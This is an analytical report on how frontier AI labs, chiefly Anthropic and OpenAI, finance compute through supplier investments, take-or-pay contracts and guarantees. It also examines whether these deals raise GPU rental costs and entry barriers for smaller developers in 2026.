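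| Google | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | 33% |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | At least $44.9 billion from Microsoft, November 2026 to June 2033 | 33% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion of notes | $125.2 billion, five-year lease | 34% |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion | Up to 2 gigawatts of chips | About 7% |

The figures for minimum purchases from the three cloud companies come from Sean. The Microsoft contract began in November 2025 as a $30 billion commitment to its Azure cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), and the minimum has since risen by half. The investments from Microsoft and Nvidia could have covered half of the original commitment. AMD's percentage is a rough estimate based on Bernstein's figure of $35.7 billion for a one-gigawatt AMD site, which includes buildings and other things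 AMD doesn't sell.

All three cloud contracts are take-or-pay. Google's and Amazon's require Anthropic to pay a "true-up" if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if Anthropic bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion. But Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. That right could matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were delayed.

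Under these terms, Anthropic bears the cost if its customers want less AI than it expected, and the cloud company goes unpaid if the data center is late. A cloud company can show the minimum to its lenders and shareholders as future business. Amazon's $110 billion equals about 19% of the order backlog its cloud division reported in September.

The suppliers' own money is also conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its remaining $30 billion to revenue targets, while Amazon's later payments depend on how much capacity is delivered. Anthropic blacked out the targets and chip prices in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how likely it is to receive the full amounts.

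Investors get less control than the size of their investments would suggest. Amazon's stake can't exceed 12%. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

Broadcom's $42 billion is closer to deferred rent than to an investment. Anthropic can pay part of its quarterly chip rent with notes, which are written promises to pay later, and receives no cash from them. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%.

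The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, though Anthropic didn't expect to issue any before its listing, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% that lenders charged on the part of the earlier chip deal that Broadcom didn't guarantee, so Broadcom doesn't seem to be giving Anthropic especially cheap credit. Anthropic does get more time to pay for up to a third of the lease.

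Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's position as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. Broadcom is exposed too, because use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to an April Broadcom filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

AMD's investment in Anthropic accompanies an order for chips that the companies plan to have running in 2027, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. In October 2025, AMD had instead offered OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to use them in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The warrants are in effect a discount on the chips, paid in AMD shares, that a small customer paying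 the list price does not get.

### What happened to Nvidia's $100 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as the capacity was installed. Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*, reported that the deal was still not final in December. It never became a final agreement in that form.

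Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would take part in OpenAI's next funding round, potentially with "the largest investment we've ever made", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reported that the $100 billion plan became a $30 billion equity stake.

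Nvidia then offered to back OpenAI with its own credit. The two companies discussed a guarantee of as much as $250 billion for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. By mid-August, the planned amount was under $120 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). The guarantee's final limit was $105 billion.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes Nvidia's commitment to the OpenAI project as a residual-value guarantee covering the data center, power and transmission lines. Nvidia will pay only if the guarantee is called on, up to a limit of $105 billion, although Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) described the deal as an agreement to "spend" up to that amount. The limit is about $25 billion per gigawatt, twice Epoch AI's estimate for land, buildings and utility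 works. The power and transmission costs may explain much of the difference.

SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts should open by 2028. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT power with a guarantee, has an option on another 3.75 gigawatts and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (NVIDIA, 2026). In return for the guarantee, Nvidia secures a large site for its chips at a time when powered sites are scarce.

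Guarantees let chip makers support far more construction than they could pay for in cash. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say the Anthropic chip deal is the first from a platform that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by the end of 2028. NVIDIA has announced similar plans with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion from outside investors, but the plans still need final agreements.

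### Would a smaller lab get the same terms?

Lenders rarely announce that they have turned a company down, so the evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic had no credit rating, and Semafor compared Broadcom's guarantee to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment. With the guarantee, most of the debt carried 5.75% interest. Meta paid 7.5% on bonds for a Texas data center in the summer of 2026, though the two debts may differ in other ways, such as how long they last.

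Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deal that financing is unlikely to hold back the leading labs in the near term. It considers the deal a good test because Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the construction program, and much of the financing came together before its revenue jumped. But Smalera reported that investors' orders for the chip debt, which is more than two-thirds of the total, were due in late May, by which time Anthropic had announced annualised revenue of over $47 billion. The deal is therefore weaker evidence than Epoch AI suggests about a lab with $9 billion in revenue, and very little evidence about one with $100 million.

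A supplier also has less reason to guarantee a small lab's debts. Broadcom expects $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year, and Anthropic is likely to be its largest compute customer in calendar 2027. A large, well-known customer can also help a chip maker persuade others that its products work. An order for a few hundred chips is worth much less to a supplier, even if it comes from a financially sound lab.

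Small deals are also expensive to arrange relative to their size. Setting up a special-purpose vehicle requires lawyers, lenders and a schedule for releasing the money. If this cost a hypothetical $20 million, it would add less than 0.1% to a $34.5 billion deal but 40% to a $50 million one. A small lab would do better to rent from a neocloud, which can spread its own borrowing costs over many customers.

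Still, suppliers sometimes guarantee the debts of smaller companies. Google supported TeraWulf and Cipher, two former bitcoin miners that Semafor thought might otherwise have been unable to borrow. Both had sites with electricity, which Google needed. A small lab with something equally valuable to a supplier might also get help, for example if its software made a new type of chip much more useful.

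A newcomer that can't borrow at all, or can't get a guarantee in time to reserve a site, probably faces a much bigger obstacle than one that has to pay a higher interest rate. Paying 8.5% instead of 5.75% on the $26 billion of servers and networking in a gigawatt would add about $0.7 billion a year at first, or 8% of the annual cost of owning that gigawatt. At 15%, the extra interest would be $2.4 billion, or 28%. If the incumbents never had to pay those rates, the difference would be a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, but a fairly modest one.

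### Are the deals circular?

Critics of these deals say that the suppliers are paying for their own sales. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue, though none of that money came from the lab's customers. Other investors may take those sales as evidence of demand and bid up Nvidia's shares, which would make it easier for Nvidia to finance the next deal.

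Suppliers can also profit on paper as the value of their stakes rises. Smalera cites a Fortune report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Amazon and Google came from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. The accounts are hard for outsiders to check. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 supply, investment and hosting relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

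Another concern is what happens if one company fails. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies. Semafor recalled the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When their ratings fell, so did the ratings of the bonds they had insured. Broadcom and Nvidia are safer guarantors because they have large profits from other customers, but many of those customers are also AI companies and could run into financial trouble at the same time.

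The main reply is that outside customers now pay for much of the compute. According to Kahn, Anthropic had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. That more than covered the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers and the $9.7 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure for research. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost 58 cents for every dollar of revenue.

Anthropic can't have used up much of its investors' money on compute so far. At the end of September, it had about $131 billion in cash, almost as much as it had ever raised, although unpaid bills and advance payments from customers can affect that balance. Its suppliers also provided less than a quarter of the money in its largest funding rounds. Cloud companies provided $15 billion (23%) of the $65 billion it raised in May, and chip makers and cloud companies provided $26 billion (22%) of the $117.6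 billion from its listing.

Most of Anthropic's demand for the compute it has already used therefore seems real rather than created by its suppliers. Nobody knows whether customers will want as much compute as it has promised to buy. The evidence for real demand is also weaker for OpenAI, which reportedly had about $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around minus 122%. That implies an operating loss of about $7 billion in three months. OpenAI still depends heavily on investors, including Nvidia.

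Supplier support can affect competition even when real customers pay for the compute. A lab that receives shares, deferred rent or a guarantee may be able to order chips earlier and in larger quantities than a rival with an equally good model. That advantage could become a barrier to entry if suppliers support only a few labs and their support gives those labs priority for scarce capacity.

### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

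Anthropic has to reserve compute years before it knows how much it will sell. According to EconoTimes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that reserving too little capacity could send customers to competitors and reserving too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which is about 15% of the $70.7 billion it owes over the twelve months from October 2026 and about 1% of its total obligations.

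If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion. Together with its nearly $250 billion of cash, that would cover the $451.6 billion of payments due by then and leave about $85 billion, or $20 billion a year, for salaries, taxes, new compute and everything else. If revenue fell by 30% and stayed there, the cash and revenue together would roughly equal the payments, leaving nothing for those other expenses.

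These estimates leave out interest, new funding, sales growth and any contracts that fall through. Sales have grown fast, but the compute and infrastructure bill grew faster in the third quarter, by 77%. Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar of that bill, less than the "more than two dollars" that Kahn had reported from the October prospectus.

Contracts that help a lab grow quickly could also make a fall in revenue more dangerous, because some of its suppliers' support could disappear just when the lab needed it. Google could withhold part of its $30 billion if Anthropic missed the revenue targets. Anthropic has also warned that certain defaults could make much of its lease debt to Broadcom due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion of notes to pay that debt.

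Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. This passes some of its take-or-pay risk on to them. It could also make entry harder for a new lab, because a customer that has committed its AI budget to Anthropic for several years has less reason to try a competitor, even one with a cheaper model.

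## Do the large contracts leave smaller developers with less or dearer compute?

When Anthropic reserves a chip for five years, other developers have less compute only if the owner would have bought the chip without Anthropic's promise to pay for it. Large contracts cover some chips that owners would have bought anyway and some that they wouldn't have, and the balance can change within months.

### How a large buyer can raise its rivals' costs

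*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), by Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop, describes how a firm can gain by making its rivals' inputs scarcer or more expensive. Rivals with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its own price. Alcoa, the American aluminum company, once got power companies to promise not to supply electricity to other aluminum makers. Krattenmaker and Salop would ask whether such a contract significantly raises rivals' costs and whether it also gives the firm the power to raise prices.

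A firm can have a similar effect just by buying a lot, as Salop explained in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (2005). A large buyer that bids up the price of an input also pays more, so it gains only if its selling price rises by more than its own costs. A lab that has reserved years of compute at fixed prices is partly protected, because it pays the higher rent only on additional capacity, while a newcomer pays it on all of its compute.

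A lab's contract can have these effects even if the lab doesn't intend them. If the lab rents 50,000 chips, the remaining chips cost a startup the same whether the lab wanted to serve its customers or harm its competitors, though its intent may matter to a court.

Large compute contracts raise smaller developers' costs only if they cover much of the supply those developers could use and suppliers can't quickly add more. The remaining capacity must also be more expensive or worse, and smaller developers must have no good substitute for it.

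The speed of supply makes a big difference. A simple approximation is

price rise ≈ extra demand ÷ (supply response + demand response)

where extra demand is a percentage of the market and each response is the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. Suppose, as an invented example, that the large labs order an extra 10% of the market's capacity, and that buyers as a whole use 0.5% less compute for each 1% rise in price. If nobody can install more chips, the price rises by about 20%. If each 1% rise in price also brings 2% more chips, the price rises by only 4%. The same contracts could therefore cause serious trouble for a few months and very little after two years.

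### How much of the usable supply do the contracts cover?

OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, which isn't enough to corner the market. But much of the rest belongs to companies that use their own chips, so smaller developers can't rent all of it. They need chips that somebody will rent out soon, and there is no good public estimate of how many there are.

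SpaceX's leases show how much rentable capacity a few tenants can take. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble using its Colossus 1 site for its own model, Grok, because of mismatched chips and delays in the links to its other data centers. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead, and the two companies later added more capacity.

Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for compute from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month under a lease that runs to June 2029. SpaceX charges large customers about $11 per chip-hour for Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. At that price, the two leases would cover about 500,000 chips, and possibly more, since Anthropic also rents older,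 cheaper chips.

That is a lot of capacity for two tenants, but only about 3% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026. The comparison is rough because those chips vary greatly in power, but it suggests that no single lease of this kind could change world prices much.

Colossus 1 already existed when Anthropic rented it, so the lease removed chips that SpaceX could have offered to others. But most of the capacity in Anthropic's deal for Google's chips probably wouldn't exist without Anthropic's promise to pay rent. That deal can hurt other developers only indirectly, by using memory, factory time and electricity that could have gone to someone else's chips.

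Some smaller firms had trouble finding compute in 2026. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it to customers running AI models. These startups were finding it harder to get enough capacity, and some had begun to buy chips.

The leading labs were short of compute too. In October, a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), described bitter rivals forming alliances for compute and executives having to intervene personally. Demand seems to have outgrown supply for nearly everyone. If the large contracts had simply moved the shortage onto small developers, the labs that signed them should have had enough compute.

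### How quickly can supply grow?

In June, JPMorgan forecast that chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to a report in The Information quoted by Parekh. The increase in 2027 alone would be about 14 times the 500,000 chips in the SpaceX estimate. Computing power will probably grow faster than shipments, because new chips tend to be more powerful than older ones.

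However, a chip is useful only once it is installed in a data center with power. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese summary of rental data, warns that future chip supply may exceed what data centers can install. Working compute could then remain scarce even if chips were plentiful.

Memory and packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, also limit chip production, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). In *The AI Bullwhip* (2026), the venture capitalist Tunguz argues that shortages move from one component to the next, from AI chips in 2023 to memory, then ordinary processors, and hard disks in 2026, and that each shortage takes years to clear and leaves costs higher than before. Tunguz puts the cost of building data centers at $20 billion per gigawatt, compared with Epoch AI's $12 billion.

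Anthropic's experience with the neocloud Lambda also suggests that new capacity was hard to replace in late 2026. Lambda missed a data center deadline, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel a $34.9 billion server lease, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's 10 November filing. Anthropic said it had no plans to cancel. It may have other reasons to stay, but a customer with easy alternatives would probably have at least used the right to cancel as leverage to bargain.

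Compute supply responds strongly over two years but weakly over a few months, so other firms' contracts pose much less risk to a smaller developer that can plan two years ahead than to one that has just raised money and wants to start training next month.

### What renters paid in 2026

Rental prices rose sharply in the autumn, then fell back. The best public figures come from Ornn, which publishes an index of what renters actually paid. The table uses the Ornn figures given in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a forum post that reproduces a 财联社 article. The peak prices are calculated from the percentage falls.

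| Nvidia chip | Peak price per chip-hour | Price around 23 November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (older) | $7.77 on 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $9.95 on 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $14.30 in mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

Even after the fall, rental prices were well above their summer level. 中财网 gives Ornn's price for a B200 as $8.92 in early December, up 40% from $6.38 three months earlier.

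These prices are also far above the cost of providing the chips. Bernstein estimates that a 72-chip Blackwell system costs $4.13 million, or about $57,400 per chip. An owner who rented out a chip continuously at $8.92 an hour would recover that in just under nine months, which agrees with the payback period 中财网 reports. Spread over five years, the hardware costs $1.31 an hour. Adding buildings, electricity and other expenses in the proportions of Epoch AI's model brings the total to a little over $2 an hour.

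A rent about four times the average cost must include a large premium for scarcity, even though owners won't rent out every chip for every hour and a chip that earns $8.92 today may earn much less in its fourth year. Chip owners receive this premium, and newcomers without a contract from before the shortage have to pay it.

Tunguz reports that H100 chips, two steps older than the B200, rented for more than $9 an hour during a shortage in early 2023. Nvidia later eased that shortage, and the one in 2026 was new. High rents alone are therefore weak evidence of a lasting barrier to entry.

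### Why did small customers pay more than large ones?

The clearest evidence that small customers pay more than large ones comes from SpaceX's prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis told its clients in late November that SpaceX had been charging $15 to $15.50 per chip-hour for small Blackwell clusters, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid about $10 to $12.

Suppose a new lab wanted 1,000 chips for a year, which is 8.76 million chip-hours. It would pay about $134 million at the small customer's price of $15.25 per chip-hour, 39% more than the $96 million it would pay at the large customer's price of $11. With $96 million, it could get only about 720 chips at the higher price. If compute made up 60% of the lab's costs at the lower price, paying the higher price would raise its total costs by 23%.

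However, SpaceX may not have been a typical compute provider. Its asking price for small clusters was above the October peak in Ornn's B300 index, and about 40% above the index in late November. The index records completed deals rather than asking prices, so a small developer that shopped around could probably have paid less.

Part of the gap could have come from ordinary business costs, since a cloud company that builds capacity for customers with weak credit may have to borrow at higher rates. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7% on 96% of its debt because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings, while buyers of its ordinary bonds want 15% to 16%. An extra 8.5 percentage points on a $57,400 chip adds about $4,900 a year, or 56 cents an hour. That explains only a small part of SpaceX's $4.25 gap, and is probably an overestimate,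 because investors who demand 15% are also worried about CoreWeave itself.

The length of the contract may matter more than the size of the buyer. Even Anthropic, one of the world's largest buyers of compute, said in its November filing that it pays significantly more for compute at short notice. A small developer that can't commit for years would also pay more, even if nobody charged it extra for being small.

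A small developer could sign a long contract, but that is dangerous for a young company. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, recalled that during the 2022 shortage startups signed "crazy three- and four-year deals" without knowing whether they would survive that long. Nebius sells this kind of capacity, and his remarks come from The Information's sponsored write-up of an event. They don't show that startups were signing such deals in 2026, but they illustrate the choice startups face. An established lab can sign for five years with much less risk of having no use for the chips.

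SpaceX then cut its price for small clusters to $10–12, the same as its price for large ones. Small customers had more likely been paying extra because chips were scarce, as reported in the 财联社 article, than mainly because of higher administrative costs or credit risk. A gap caused mainly by those could hardly have disappeared in a few weeks.

### Can smaller developers use something else?

A developer that finds Blackwell chips too expensive can often use older ones. Chernin noted that customers were still using chips from Ampere, an Nvidia generation that came out in 2020, because some work doesn't need more speed or memory. A developer can also get by with fewer chips. The video app Higgsfield gained 11 million users in five months and couldn't afford to rent enough chips to serve them all at once. It wrote software to predict demand, gave priority to regions that brought in more revenue,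 and reserved faster, better video generation for paying users.

Developers who build on another company's model have an even better substitute, because they buy tokens instead of renting chips. A token is a short piece of text, and model developers usually charge by the number of tokens their models read and write. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during the 2026 chip shortage, while chip rents rose. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

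Smaller developers that ran their own models and sold access to them were in a much worse position. B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh. A developer that rented at the index price and matched Anthropic's price cuts would have needed 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep its compute bill at the same share of its revenue. Better software and smaller models can greatly increase the number of tokens per chip-hour, but nearly tripling it in three months would be difficult.

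This is probably the strongest evidence that long contracts put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A lab whose rent is fixed for several years can cut its prices during a shortage, and a competitor that rents month by month then has to cut its prices too, even though its rent has risen. The advantage is limited, because Anthropic also pays shortage prices for the compute it rents at short notice.

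Krattenmaker and Salop were also concerned that companies could use this kind of advantage to charge customers more, but there is little sign that the labs can do so. OpenAI and Anthropic are cutting prices to win customers from each other. The theory would fit much better if smaller developers left the market and token prices then rose.

Developers have poorer substitutes for compute when training models than when serving customers. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a large training run, so they need fast connections. A developer can't replace one well-connected cluster with ten small groups of chips in different cities without losing a lot of speed. A developer that can cheaply rent a few hundred chips to serve its customers may therefore still be unable to get a training cluster at a reasonable price.

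### The market turned in November

In late November, capacity began to return to the market. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, though IT之家 describes this only as a possibility. SpaceX was already offering those chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per chip per hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. A new lab that rented 1,000 of them for a year would pay about $44 million, less than half the cost of 1,000 Blackwells at $11 per chip per hour.

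The supply of used and idle capacity was growing elsewhere too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus in the weeks before its publication. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reported that some AI developers had rented more than they needed, and that a well-known startup earning tens of millions of dollars a month had begun renting out its excess.

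Resale helps newcomers by giving them another source of chips, often in the smaller quantities they want. It also makes long contracts less risky, since a developer that fails can recover some of its rent by subletting. If a startup had signed for 1,000 chips at $15.25 an hour each and could sublet them for only $11, it would still lose about $37 million a year.

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, although it competes with both in AI models. Such resale also counts against the idea that AI companies are hoarding chips to keep them from rivals, because a company that wanted to do that would leave its spare chips idle, or at least avoid renting them to other developers.

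On 4 December, SemiAnalysis said that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 had fallen 10% in November, with many contracts recording their first monthly decline, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026). That seems to conflict with reports from the day before, including McKay's, that the main price indices were fairly steady. Some of the difference comes from what each source measures. B200 rents had barely changed since late November and were still far above their September level, while the B300 had risen more in the autumn and had further to fall. The indices also rely mostly on data from neoclouds, as McKay notes, and cover the much larger hyperscalers less well.

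Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, argued that the averages combine two separate markets. He said prices were falling for clusters of up to about 5,000 chips but rising for large clusters with fast connections, some of them significantly, and that SpaceX's average rent per chip was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Gavin Baker, an early investor in Nvidia, put the threshold lower, saying companies looking for at least 1,024 chips couldn't find enough even if they paid more than November's prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

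Both men gain from a strong market for chips, so their statements are weak evidence. SpaceX's behavior gives Musk's version some support, since he says the company urgently wants to rent GB300s that are already running so that it can keep the unrented part of Colossus 2 for training. If he is right, a developer that needs a few hundred chips to run a model should have little trouble getting them, while one that needs a few thousand closely linked chips for training may still struggle. Baker's threshold of 1,024 chips would put the lab in the earlier example on the edge of the shortage.

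### A temporary shortage or a lasting barrier?

If a temporary shortage is causing the high rents, they should fall towards the cost of owning chips as new capacity opens in 2027, for small customers as well as large ones. With a lasting barrier, small customers would keep paying more than large ones even when owners had idle chips, or would keep waiting longer for delivery.

The available price data can't show whether the large contracts leave smaller developers with less or dearer compute, because the purchases they cover are rarely comparable. A proper test would compare what large and small customers pay for the same chip, with the same network quality and contract length. If most of the price gap disappeared once contract length was equal, smaller developers would need help with the risk of long contracts more than with access to chips. If it disappeared once network quality was equal,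 the shortage would be in training clusters. If it remained after adjusting for both, and for differences in credit, large buyers would have an advantage that counts as a barrier to entry under Stigler's definition.

Comparing chip prices with and without guaranteed delivery would also be informative. A newcomer that can rent at $9 but has to wait a year faces a barrier that an hourly price index doesn't record. Anthropic blacked out the chip prices in the large contracts it published, so those contracts can't be used for this comparison.

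Changes in the large leases could provide better evidence. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that its lease with SpaceX wouldn't continue beyond mid-2027, according to IT之家. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted much more capacity. After early 2027, the lease can end on ninety days' notice. At $11 per chip per hour, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 390,000 chips. If Anthropic leaves and rents for similar clusters soon drop, its lease was probably keeping them high. If rents hardly move, the lease probably had little effect on other developers, unless Anthropic rented the same amount elsewhere.

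Other events will make the result harder to interpret. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which could send more chips to the United States whatever the large labs do. Nvidia's next generation of chips will arrive at about the same time. According to Phillips, AI spending has also slowed even as usage has surged, so rents could fall because of weaker demand.

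New limits on construction could instead raise rents, and would be the easiest way for a temporary shortage to become a lasting barrier to entry. McKay reports that a growing number of Democrats in Congress want restrictions on where companies can build data centers, a pause in construction, or both. Such laws might let labs out of some contracts for unfinished sites. But labs would keep the capacity they have in finished buildings, while a newcomer couldn't order more at any price.

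## How have newer and smaller developers entered anyway?

The number of serious AI developers has kept growing despite the large compute contracts. New labs have raised billions of dollars, and Chinese developers with poor access to the best chips have come within a few months of the American leaders. But nearly all of these developers entered as followers, and the cost of leading rises several-fold a year.

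### What it costs to train a leading model

The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates. Those estimates cover hardware and energy but not staff. In an older study of rising training costs, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model and energy for 2–6%. It also forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

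They may have passed it already. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 940 septillion (9.4 × 10²⁶) calculations to train, the highest estimate in the database that Our World in Data draws on. A simple formula turns calculations into money:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per hour × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion calculations a second. If OpenAI had used H100s at 30% of that speed and paid $2 an hour for each, the run would have cost about $1.8 billion. OpenAI probably used newer chips that do more work per dollar, so the real cost was probably lower.

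The final training run also accounts for less than half of developers' spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the models each company released and divided it by the company's spending on research compute, allowing three months between spending and release.

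| Developer | Research compute over a year | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

The rest went to smaller experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million.

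Anthropic's research bill is now far larger. By Kahn's figures, it was $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers. The $9.7 billion probably includes research costs other than compute, such as salaries, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower figure for all of Anthropic's compute in the same six months. If the whole $2.4 billion went on compute, about $6.5 billion was left for research compute, still nearly three times as much. Anthropic can pay for this out of sales, but a lab without customers has to raise the money from investors.

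Anthropic reached the frontier while spending far less on compute than it does now. Its compute cost $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A new lab with $3 billion could have paid Anthropic's 2023 bill almost seven times over, but the same money would cover less than a month at the recent rate. Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs would predict roughly this, because the leaders' own spending raises the cost of joining them.

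### New labs with famous founders

Thinking Machines Lab has gone furthest of the new labs in securing compute. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised $2 billion in its first round. In March 2026, the company announced a partnership with Nvidia to install at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, along with a "significant investment" from Nvidia of undisclosed size (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026).

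Thinking Machines Lab can't afford a gigawatt of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so the company's first funding round would cover less than three months. In September it was in talks to raise $5–6 billion more, about half of it from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). By November it was seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation, after talks at $50 billion had broken down, according to DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*. That source is a machine-written Chinese news brief and needs confirmation.

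If Nvidia did invest $2.5–3 billion, that would be about a tenth of the price of the Rubin systems in a one-gigawatt site, by Bernstein's figures. The cloud companies and chip makers that offered Anthropic money mostly offered between a quarter and a third of what it was buying from them. Counting Nvidia's earlier investment would narrow the gap, but a new lab seems to get the same kind of help as Anthropic on a smaller scale.

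The forecasting company FutureSearch's median estimate is that Thinking Machines will have 0.7 gigawatts of dedicated compute at the end of 2028. That would be less than a twentieth of the capacity projected for Anthropic that year. Nearly all of the uncertainty in that estimate is about how much of the Nvidia gigawatt will be running by then.

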